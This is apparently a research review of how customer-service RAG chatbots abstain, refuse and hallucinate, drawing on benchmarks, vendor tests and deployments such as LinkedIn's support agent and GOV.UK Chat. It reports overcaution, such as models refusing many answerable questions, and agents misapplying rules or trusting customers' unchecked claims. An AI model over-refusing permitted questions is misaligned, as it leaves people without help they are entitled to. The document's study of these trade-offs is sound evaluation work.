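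Much of that second change comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell by more than half, to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, so searching hurt most of them only slightly.

The two benchmarks also test different kinds of recognition. A model can detect the flaw in the tiger question without reading anything, so searching adds little and may distract it. The copper horse armor question looks ordinary until the model reads which materials the wiki covers. A customer's question about an undocumented rule is usually more like the horse armor question. A vague question that could refer to several products is more like the Georgia question, and on such questions the nine models abstained only 22.0% of the time with search.

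The studies agree on the effect of repeated searching. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but its abstention rate kept falling. GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question when all the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable, as is normal in a customer chat.

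Their most useful result for companies is that the models abstained far more often when the retrieved text indicated that a question had no answer. For unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, but 89–99% of the time when all of it indicated that there was none. Such negative evidence made up only 13–22% of the retrieved documents, since people mostly write down what is the case. A company can add statements of what it doesn't offer or hasn't decided, such as Air Canada's list of excluded bereavement requests, but this may not be enough. When the researchers added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low.

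### Passages that support a wrong answer

Text can be sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense and still be false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested the effect of an instruction to abstain in that case. The experiment used 1,000 general-knowledge questions and gave three small open models five passages per question. In one condition, all five passages were on related subjects but lacked the answer. In another, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, for example by changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. This condition covered the 532 questions for which a clean replacement was possible.

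The models were prompted to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was misleading. Of the answers given with a misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were correct. When the models were told to reason first, they still answered 37.8% of the questions that came with a misleading passage.

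The instruction tells a model to check whether the passages contain an answer, and a misleading passage does contain one. It is debatable whether a model that follows such a passage has failed to abstain, because it had little besides its own memory to check the text against, and the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly from memory alone. Telling a company's chatbot to abstain when information is missing therefore provides little protection against outdated pages.

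Setiawan also had the models compare each answer with what they remembered and abstain if the two conflicted. This cut answers based on misleading passages to 13.3%. But when all five passages were sound, the models answered only 33.4% of the questions, compared with 79.3% under the plain instruction. The models were compressed and had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may resist misleading passages better or have better memories to compare them with.

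### What caution costs

Setiawan's models declined almost every question whose answer was missing, whereas the models in DeclineCraft tried to answer about 30% of such questions after one search. One reason may be that Setiawan's prompt restricted the models to the passages. Thakur and colleagues tried a similar restriction on six open models, using 542 of their questions, each with one passage. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. Under the usual prompt, which let them draw on memory, they declined 5–19% of the answerable questions.

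Not all of those refusals were mistakes by the model, because the prompt often lacked the answer. The single passage it contained was the one the question came from only 46% of the time. For the customer this is still over-refusal, because the answer was in the knowledge base. The remedy is to improve the search, since a model that refused less often would have to answer these questions without support.

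A chatbot that declined every question would never invent an answer, so any measure of abstention needs a second measure beside it. The table compares some of DeclineCraft's models after one search. Abstain-R1 and Trust-Align are small models that other researchers trained specifically to abstain.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
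| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking on | 15.6% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |

A small increase in correct abstentions can come with far fewer attempts at answerable questions. Suppose customers ask 100 questions and the documents lack the answer to 10. At these rates, replacing Gemma 4 31B with Trust-Align 3B would produce, on average, 0.6 more correct abstentions, but it would also leave about 47 more of the 90 answerable questions without an attempted answer.

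Before its special training, the model behind Trust-Align 3B correctly declined only 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, so the training had a large effect. But it did not make the model much better at choosing which questions to decline. The original model was 43.2% accurate on the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align, because its developers trained it to answer only when the documents state the answer, while DeclineCraft also gives credit for answers from memory.

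Abstain-R1 3B started from the same model and comes with its own prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave that prompt to the original model, without the special training, its correct abstention rose to 75.7%, most of the way to Abstain-R1's 87.7%. A company that sees a high score for a specially trained model should therefore ask how the original model scores with the same prompt.

A model that rarely invents answers may also refuse too many questions it should answer, as GPT-4o did in another test. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced defects into the questions or their passages, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. Questions with mild defects were still answerable, but more serious defects called for a refusal. In the single-passage version, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the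 questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Needless refusals would probably be rarer for questions without defects.

Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the model also identified the right kind of defect. By that standard, the best of more than 30 models scored 73.0% with a single passage and 47.4% with several documents. Counting all refusals would give higher scores, but the reason for a refusal matters in customer service because a customer can clarify an ambiguous question, while only the company can resolve a contradiction between its documents.

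Better instructions sometimes improve abstention with little loss of accuracy. In the over-searching study, showing six models examples of appropriate abstention raised their abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that the best prompt they tried improved the handling of unanswerable requests by about 80%, with little effect on answerable ones. They also tested 27 combinations of search method, reranker and language model, and none was best on all four of their question sets.

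Because the best set-up depends on the documents, Peng and colleagues built software that can take any knowledge base and generate requests it doesn't answer. To produce a question about missing knowledge, the software extracts key phrases from the documents, finds recent news articles on the same subjects and writes a question from one of them. It then searches the knowledge base and discards the question if a retrieved passage answers it. The software also produces five other kinds of request, including ones that omit a necessary detail, such as "Is a pet allowed?", which doesn't specify a location.

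The researchers rated missing knowledge as one of the easier kinds for models to handle and missing details as the hardest. DeclineCraft suggests that missing knowledge is not always easy, especially when the documents cover things similar to the one asked about. An example is a company whose documents describe five similar subscriptions but not the sixth it has just launched.

### Commercial products

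Few experiments of this kind test complete products that companies can buy. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three, from CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI and Google. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which gives them a commercial interest in the result. They gave each product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 lacked the answer. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries", because any answer to one of them must have come from outside the documents.

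| Product | Language model | Canary trials answered | Wrong answers among these | All questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 | 3 | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 | 6 | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 | 20 | 0.2% |

When the documents lacked the answer, Google's product still answered 98.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for OpenAI's and 16.7% for CustomGPT.ai's. With only 18 questions, the gap between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products is too small to mean anything, but Google's product clearly behaved differently. The instructions don't explain this difference. The authors told the Google and OpenAI products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, and found out afterwards that the same instruction had never reached CustomGPT.ai's.

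More than half of the Google product's canary answers were correct, because the questions concerned public facts that the model had learned. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that the same tendency to answer would produce fabrications about private documents, whose contents the model has not learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also compared only one configuration of each product, and limits on their Google account led them to use a Flash model instead of the larger Pro version.

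CustomGPT.ai's caution also led it to decline 289 questions that the documents did answer, or about one in ten. In 89% of these cases its search had returned no sources, so most of the refusals were a sensible response to a failed search. When the authors deducted four points for each wrong answer and counted every canary answer as wrong, OpenAI's product came first and CustomGPT.ai, the authors' own product, came last of the three, though not significantly behind Google's. That result and the authors' decision to publish all the replies and grades are some reassurance about their conflict of interest.

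A company that builds its own chatbot should test candidate models with documents, because how often a model guesses can change greatly once it has them. In DeclineCraft, Gemma 4 31B with thinking off abstained correctly on only 6.0% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 83.3% after one search. Qwen3 30B-A3B, also with thinking off, abstained correctly far more often than Gemma without retrieval, at 49.0%, but its rate after one search was 44.7%.

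## Experiments in which the documents contain the answer

Even when a company's documents cover a customer's question, a chatbot can miss the relevant passage or misuse it. The simplest experiments leave out the search by giving a model one document and checking whether its answer adds anything the document doesn't support.

### Keeping to a single document

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public hallucination leaderboard, which it relaunched with longer and harder texts in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article, infer nothing, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries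 that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model did summarise.

At the relaunch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several more capable models had higher rates, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 at over 10% each, possibly because stronger models draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when they are correct. Rates were also higher for longer articles and for complex ones, such as a technical manual for a processor. Newer models have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are better evidence about what makes the task hard than about current products.

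Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if companies think the problem is common. The rates also depend on HHEM's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model whose summaries were all faithful would still have a measured hallucination rate of 3%.

Google DeepMind (2024) and Google Research run a similar test called FACTS Grounding, which includes questions about a document as well as summaries. According to The Decoder, its documents come from fields such as finance, retail, medicine and law, and human evaluators wrote and verified the tasks so that none requires expert knowledge or mathematics. Several LLM judges (language models that grade another model's answers) score each response, and the benchmark averages their scores. According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, the judges first check whether the response fully addresses the request,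 and then whether the document supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by writing very little.

FACTS Grounding is now one of the four parts of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which averages each model's accuracy over a public and a private set of questions. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall when the suite appeared, and Aigazine reports that it scored 69.0 on the grounding part. It therefore fell short on about 31% of FACTS Grounding but only 13.6% of Vectara's test. These results don't conflict, because FACTS also penalises responses that don't address the request, and the tests use different documents, tasks and judges.

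A summarising test only partly resembles customer service. Vectara's length limit forces a model to leave out at least four-fifths of the text, so the test can't treat an omission as an error. A summary of Air Canada's bereavement page could omit the rule that completed trips don't qualify and get a perfect score, yet still mislead a customer in Jake Moffatt's position. The model also works from one document that it can assume is relevant, and it doesn't have to apply a rule to anyone's circumstances. The questions in FACTS Grounding are somewhat closer to what customers ask, but that test also supplies the right document in advance.

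### A simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) imitates customer service more closely. It uses an invented bank, Rho-Bank, with 698 documents about its accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. An AI agent, here meaning a chatbot that can also change a customer's account, has to handle 97 requests. On average, a request requires information from 18.6 documents and takes about 9.5 actions in the bank's software. The agent starts with 14 software tools and can unlock 51 more, but only after finding them in the documents.

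Another language model, GPT-5.2, plays the customer, following a script for how to respond to the agent's actions. In one task, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. Under the bank's procedure, the agent must first check the age of the account and look for pending disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance. It should find that Nakamura owes $75 and take the payment. It should then check whether the bank has tried to keep this customer in the past year, and record the reason for leaving. Finally, because Nakamura has held the card for three years, the agent should offer to waive the fee for a year.

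The simulated customer is scripted to accept the waiver but not to ask for it, because Nakamura doesn't know it exists. An agent that skips this part of the procedure will close the card, as the customer asked, and fail the task. When the conversation ends, software compares the bank's records with the correct final state, and the task counts as completed only if they match.

The researchers gave the agents access to the documents in several ways. In some tests, the agent used a keyword or embedding search that returned ten documents at a time. In others, it searched and opened the files by typing commands. The researchers also tried supplying exactly the documents each task required, and putting the whole knowledge base in the prompt. The table shows the share of tasks four models completed, all with a high level of reasoning.

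| Model | Searching by typed commands | Required documents supplied | Whole knowledge base in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | Did not fit |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Poor searching explains some of the failures. Even with typed commands, Claude Opus 4.5 found only about 62% of the required material on average, and GPT-5.2 found about 46%. But GPT-5.2 completed slightly more tasks than Opus, so finding the text was only part of the problem. When given exactly the right documents, the best model still failed about 60% of the tasks.

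Neither adding a reranker to the search engine nor having it return 20 documents instead of 10 significantly changed the share of tasks completed. Reasoning had a larger effect. When the researchers supplied the required documents, GPT-5.2 completed 32.7% of tasks with high reasoning and 15.7% with reasoning switched off.

A configuration may be too slow for a company to use, even if it scores best. With typed commands and high reasoning, GPT-5.2 took about 26 minutes per task, and its median reply took about three minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 completed nearly as many tasks, taking about three minutes per task.

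### Putting every document in the prompt

Rho-Bank's documents total 194,562 tokens, just under Anthropic's suggested limit of 200,000 for skipping search, but putting all of them in the prompt gave poor results. GPT-5.2 completed 32.7% of tasks when it had only the required documents and 11.9% when it had all of them. The required text was in the prompt both times, so the hundreds of other documents caused the drop. All three models that could fit the whole knowledge base in the prompt did better when they searched it instead.

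The advice may still hold for simpler uses. A model may handle a long prompt better when one passage can answer the question than when the task depends on 18 documents and a series of account changes. However, Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with the length of the article, which suggests that extra text makes errors more likely even when the model only has to write a summary.

### Repeating the same task

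Language models can respond differently each time they receive the same request, so a single success doesn't show that an agent is reliable. Shi and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent trials. If an agent completes a task in c of n trials, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. For a task completed in three of four trials, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 0.5, pass^3 is 0.25 and pass^4 is 0.

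When Claude Opus 4.5 searched with typed commands, it completed an average of 24.7% of tasks in a single attempt (pass^1) and 9.3% in all four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.2, using an embedding search, had the highest pass^4 of any agent that had to search, at 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. If Opus had had a 24.7% chance of completing each task, its pass^4 would have been about 0.4% (0.247⁴). Its actual pass^4 was higher because the tasks differ in difficulty, and Opus completed some of them every time.

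Shi and colleagues' scores fit four trials per task, which makes it possible to work out how many tasks Opus completed consistently.

| Trials completed, out of four | Tasks when Opus searched | Tasks when Opus had the required documents |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 9 | 26 |
| One to three | 35 | 28 |
| None | 53 | 43 |

Supplying the right documents nearly tripled the number of tasks that Opus completed every time, while the number it never completed fell only from 53 to 43. Better search would therefore make this agent more consistent, but there would still be many tasks that the model can't complete even when given the right text.

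A company that tried each of the 35 tasks in the middle row once before launch would see some succeed and might conclude that its chatbot could handle them. Customers who later made the same requests would get different results.

### How agents go wrong with the right text

In one task, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to have a credit limit raised. Rho-Bank automatically rejects any request for a higher limit while a dispute is pending. An agent can follow the procedures for both requests correctly and still fail if it doesn't resolve the dispute before requesting the increase. Many agents didn't connect the two rules and handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

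A chatbot that only answers questions could make an equivalent mistake. It could explain accurately how to dispute a transaction and how to request a higher limit, but not mention that doing one prevents the other. The customer would then lose the increase.

In a longer task, two such conditions appear in separate documents. Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a current account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for a customer who has a closed account. It also won't open a savings account unless the customer has an existing account at least 14 days old, and closing the current account would leave Chen with one only 12 days old. The agent has to open both new accounts before closing the old ones, and explain why to Chen, who thinks closing accounts first is more logical.

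Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failed conversation, then grouped the explanations to see which errors were common. They highlight four types of error.

| Type of error | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions | 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
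| Misjudging how products interact | 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a promotional boost, although another pays more without one |
| Ignoring the necessary order of steps | 5% | The agent files a dispute that blocks a credit-limit increase |
| Trusting the customer without checking | 4% | A customer claims that the bank has approved all disputes, and the agent pays the credits although one is still under review |

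These four types cover less than half of the failures. Their shares are also approximate, because a failed conversation can contain several mistakes and a language model assigned the explanations.

The most common type of failure in the table often begins with a vague request. The remedy may be for the chatbot to ask the customer a clarifying question, which better documents cannot replace. Xie and colleagues similarly found that models rarely abstained on questions that lacked a necessary detail. In both cases, the model assumed one meaning and answered.

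### When passages conflict

The bank's documents also contain conflicting notices. One customer, Yumi Tanaka, owns a small design studio and wants one business current account and one business savings account. After the agent rules out the accounts that don't meet her requirements, three of each type remain. The agent must choose among them using the bank's promotions, but the knowledge base contains both an October and a November promotion notice for each type. The October promotions favour different accounts from the November ones and ended on 12 November. The conversation takes place on 14 November 2025, so the agent must look up the date and ignore the October notices.

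This conflict is easier to resolve than many that companies face, because each notice includes its dates. An outdated refund page with no date is closer to the errors that Setiawan planted, which couldn't be detected from the passage alone. Rho-Bank's overall scores don't show how often agents chose an expired promotion.

The documents, the customer and the company's own records can also conflict. The customer who claims that the bank has approved every dispute contradicts the bank's software, which lists one as under review. Even copying a figure faithfully from a retrieved source can be a mistake. Under Rho-Bank's procedure for correcting cashback rewards, agents should not rely on the expected reward stored in the dispute record. They must recalculate it from the type of card, the type of purchase and any promotion in force at the time.

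Real documents are probably messier than Rho-Bank's. Shi and colleagues used language models to create a structured list of products and rules, then to write the documents from it. They did this partly to avoid accidental contradictions, so most conflicts in the knowledge base are there because a task needed them. A company whose departments have written help pages separately for ten years has no such safeguard against accidental contradictions.

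### Failed tasks and fabricated answers

The software checks the bank's records, not whether each of the agent's sentences is true, so a completion rate of 25.5% doesn't mean that the agent invented something in the other 74.5% of conversations. An agent that forgets to offer Nakamura the fee waiver fails even if everything it says is true. An agent could also tell a customer about an invented fee and still pass, as long as it makes all the right changes to the account.

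Only two of the 97 tasks directly check whether the agent invents information missing from the documents. These two account for the roughly 2% of tasks that agents completed without access to the knowledge base. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about omissions and misapplied rules than about fabrication.

The tasks are also harder than most questions that a help page could answer. Many customers want to know one fact, such as the fee for a replacement card, and a chatbot that does badly at Rho-Bank could fail much less often on such questions. The agent's instructions also discourage it from transferring a customer to an employee unless it has no other option. A company could instead send disputes and account closures to its staff and let the chatbot handle the rest.

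### Scores in December 2026

The best agents have improved considerably since March. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the current version of the banking test, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026 with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The top score is about twice the best in the original study, although changes to the tasks or the testing software may account for some of the difference. The order of the three leaders means little, because each of the 97 tasks is worth about one percentage point, more than the gap between first and third.

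A company that buys one of these models won't necessarily get the same results, because the software around the model also affects them. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had AI models build customer-service agents. The models could interview a simulated business user, explore the company's systems, and write and test code. The researchers then tried the finished agents on the 97 banking tasks. Each model built three agents, and the score for each task came from the worst of the three.

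Under this strict measure, the agents that Claude Opus 5 built in Anthropic's Claude Code scored 24.3%, while those it built in the researchers' own agent-building software scored no more than 4%. The comparison was not equal, because Claude Code used more computation. Two human developers each built a banking agent with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and their agents averaged 9% and 21%. The developers rated this job the most difficult of the seven in the study.

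### Criticism of the benchmarks

The banking test belongs to a family of benchmarks that began with τ-bench, which simulates customers of an airline and a shop. Later versions added a telecoms company. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated these three sets of tasks into Japanese and found several faults in the originals.

About 10% of the airline and shop tasks in the original benchmark were invalid. In some, the simulated customer had several payment cards but no instruction about which one to use, so the agent could match the expected result only by luck. Even the best agent therefore could not reliably get a perfect score. Yano and colleagues repaired the invalid tasks in their Japanese version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.8% of the six faulty airline tasks in English and 77.8% of the repaired ones in Japanese.

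The scoring also favoured models that often gave empty replies or malformed commands. τ-bench treated these as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and dropped the trial from the results if the fault continued. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 4B ended half of its 150 airline trials with an empty reply, yet it scored 93.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted such replies as failures. Strong models rarely have these faults, and their scores changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.3% under the old rule and 87.3% under the new one. The flaw could mislead a company looking for a cheap model, but it doesn't explain the scores at the top of the table.

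Simulated customers can cause failures too. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, had 63 failures in the Japanese shop tasks. An LLM judge attributed 36 of them to the simulated customer and only 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues think the model playing the customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English. The problem seems much smaller at Rho-Bank. Two people with customer service experience read 194 of the banking conversations for Shi and colleagues and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success.

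Simulated customers who follow the script may still be easier to help than real ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't reproduce the slang, grammatical mistakes and varying expertise of real people. This probably makes the benchmark too easy, whereas invalid tasks make it too hard.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen of IBM had two LLM judges rate 50 airline tasks from τ³-bench, a revised benchmark whose developers had corrected earlier faults and published a list of the changes. The judges rated how well the expected behaviour in each task matched the customer's request and the airline's policy. The average ratings ranged from 3.5 to 5.3 out of 10, similar to those for benchmarks that small, weak models had generated.

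These ratings don't show that half of the tasks are wrong. τ³-bench often records only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, which Koren and colleagues say affects the ratings. A judge looking for every step that the policy requires would mark such a task down even if its outcome were correct. The judges also disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the match with the policy higher than the match with the request, and GPT-5.4 did the opposite. The judges' agreement with one person's ratings of 50 tasks from other benchmarks was only moderate to fairly strong.

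Neither critique covers the banking tasks, for which Shi and colleagues took more precautions. Two reviewers who hadn't helped create the tasks checked each one and worked through at least one correct solution using only the required documents. After the main experiments, the researchers examined the conversations again for loopholes. Some invalid tasks may remain, but they would have to be very common to explain the results. If 10% of the banking tasks were impossible, as in the early airline and shop sets, the leading agent's score of 51.3% would mean it completed 57% of the valid tasks.

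## Error rates measured in working products

Rho-Bank's customers are simulated, and most of the other experiments used questions written for a test. Few organisations publish error rates for chatbots that real people use, and those few have usually graded their own systems. LinkedIn's account is one of the more detailed and includes results from both replayed conversations and live traffic.

### LinkedIn's replayed conversations

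Wang and colleagues had four versions of LinkedIn's system answer the same 100 anonymised support conversations, several times each. One version was plain RAG, and two others let the model decide when to search. The full system was also told to base its answers on the retrieved articles, and not to use what the model had learned in training when those articles covered the question. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The production system runs on a smaller model, GPT-4o mini.

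| Version | Replies with an unsupported claim | Complete replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Model controls the search (ReAct design) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Model controls the search (OpenAI tool design) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full system | Under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Giving the model control of the search made little difference. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to the instructions about sources. That is plausible, but the full system also had a prompt that software had optimised over many rounds, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

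Omissions are now the larger problem for this system. At the rates in the last row, 1,000 replies would include fewer than one with an unsupported claim and about 122 that failed to address part of the customer's question.

The reliability of the 0.1% figure depends partly on the judge, GPT-4.1. In a separate sample of 100 chats with premium subscribers, its verdicts matched human labels 87% of the time. That is fairly good, since the three trained reviewers who produced the labels agreed with each other 92% of the time. But with 13% of its verdicts differing from the human labels, GPT-4.1 seems an imprecise way to measure a rate of one in a thousand.

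Let h be the true share of replies with an unsupported claim, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = s × h + f × (1 − h)

If the judge's measured rate of unsupported claims in the full system's replies is below 0.1%, its false-alarm rate on those replies must also be below about 0.1%. Its disagreements with people must have other causes, such as unsupported claims it missed or different views of whether a reply was relevant. If it caught only half of the unsupported claims, the true rate could be up to 0.2%, which is still low.

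A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1 was used both to improve the prompt and to measure the final error rates. LinkedIn's software generates variants of the prompt, scores them with automatic judges and keeps the best, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this process depends on GPT-4.1. Prompts selected this way may avoid the errors that GPT-4.1 detects and keep the ones it misses. Human reviewers could check for this by grading a fresh sample of the full system's replies.

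### How many answers a rate below 0.1% needs

Even a perfect judge would need a large sample to establish such a low rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 independent answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot's error rate is below 0.1%. If one answer contains an error, the company needs about 4,700 answers. A hundred error-free answers only show that the rate is probably below 3%.

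LinkedIn's test had 100 conversations, and running each one repeatedly is not the same as adding new ones. Every run has the same question and usually similar passages, so if one run goes well the next probably will too. Suppose LinkedIn ran each conversation 30 times, for 3,000 replies in all, and errors in different runs of the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula for clustered samples, the replies would contain as much information as

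3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

independent ones, enough to support a rate below about 1.5%. However many more runs LinkedIn added, the equivalent number would stay below 200. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of runs or the correlation, so nobody outside LinkedIn can work out the real limit. The test is good evidence that unsupported claims became much rarer in these 100 conversations, but it can't establish a rate below 0.1% for customers in general.

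The same problem affects the other versions. If the test amounted to 100 independent answers, a measured rate of about 5% would be consistent with any true rate from roughly 2% to 11%, so the differences between the first three versions could be due to chance. A company would have to grade about 1,800 answers to measure a 5% rate to within one percentage point.

### What the live test measured

LinkedIn then compared the full system with its previous support agent on live traffic. The older agent had a handwritten prompt, a fixed retrieval pipeline and periodic human checks. LinkedIn randomly assigned half of the users to each agent for the whole experiment. It planned to run the experiment for four weeks but stopped after two, and applied a statistical correction for ending early.

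| Outcome | Previous agent | Full system | Conversations or decisions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without an employee | 33.7% | 42.7% | About 43,000 and 46,000 |
| Cancellations completed without an employee | 61.9% | 66.6% | About 20,500 each |
| Hand-offs sent to the correct team | 38.2% | 68.8% | 356 each |

These are large, well-measured improvements, but only the third was measured by comparing the agent's output with a known right answer. A completed cancellation also leaves a record the company can check, although the company can't tell from it whether the agent explained the consequences correctly. For product questions, "resolved" means the conversation did not go to an employee. The results of the live experiment do not include how often either agent made an unsupported claim.

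The figure for product questions is in effect a containment rate, the share of conversations that end without involving an employee. The customer may have received the right answer, believed a wrong one, or given up, and a rise in containment may come from any of these.

Suppose a cautious chatbot receives 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them, 570 correctly, and hands the other 400 to employees, so its containment rate is 60%. The company then rewrites the prompt, and the chatbot answers 200 of those 400 as well, half of them correctly. Containment rises to 80%, correct answers rise from 570 to 670, and wrong answers rise from 30 to 130. A manager who sees only the containment rate would call this a success, even if employees would have answered nearly all of those 200 questions correctly.

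LinkedIn also monitored satisfaction scores, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and how often conversations went to an employee, and none of these got worse. This makes it less likely that the full system simply frustrated more people into leaving. It is weaker evidence about false answers, since a customer who believes one has no reason to complain at the time. Together, the replayed conversations and the live test suggest that much of the nine-point gain is real, but they can't show exactly how much.

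Outside comparisons of company chatbots can also fail to measure whether the answers are true. The research firm BehindLogin watched verified customers use the chatbots in 20 live banking apps. Turner reports in *New Benchmark Finds Banking Chatbots Falling Short* that only 7 of the 20 reliably understood questions in ordinary language, and 6 could complete tasks on the customer's account. A chatbot could do well on both measures and still misstate the bank's fees.

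### GOV.UK Chat

Like a company's customer chatbot, the British government's GOV.UK Chat takes questions from the public, and its RAG system answers from official guidance without human supervision. The "Human review" entry in *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the user checking the linked pages. As of October 2025, the system searched roughly 100,000 web pages, split into about 700,000 passages, and wrote its answers with Claude Sonnet 4.

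The Government Digital Service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that an early version of the GOV.UK chatbot, running on GPT-3.5, was less accurate than the government wanted. The chatbot produced a few hallucinations, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents still called the responses useful, so usefulness ratings, like containment, are a poor guide to accuracy.

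In the first of two larger pilots that followed, 10,136 people put 23,838 questions to a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automatic tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the answers that failed had answered only part of the question. The 10% of answers graded inaccurate therefore includes omissions, which LinkedIn's hallucination rate leaves out.

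The developers also report that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. They raised this rate partly by having it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous, which is also what the vague requests at Rho-Bank seemed to need. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the answers given, about 79 of every 100 questions in scope receive an accurate answer, 9 receive an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 receive none.

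The main gap in this evidence is that the Government Digital Service does not say which sample the 90% is based on. Its team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. If the figure covers all of them, the margin of sampling error is less than two percentage points, but a smaller sample would widen it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team scores groundedness, accuracy and completeness separately, but the published figure combines them, so readers can't tell how many of the failures were fabrications.

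The chatbot became available to all users of the government's app on 26 March 2026. In the seven weeks that followed, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reported that it performed as well as in the pilot. If every question had been within scope, the pilot's rates would imply about 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers.

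The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guides for the public, tested the chatbot with common tax questions in May 2026 and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot correctly answered that £5,000 of bank interest would not by itself require a tax return. But it also answered that giving a house to a sister would incur no capital gains tax, without mentioning that the tax rules generally treat a gift as a sale at market value.

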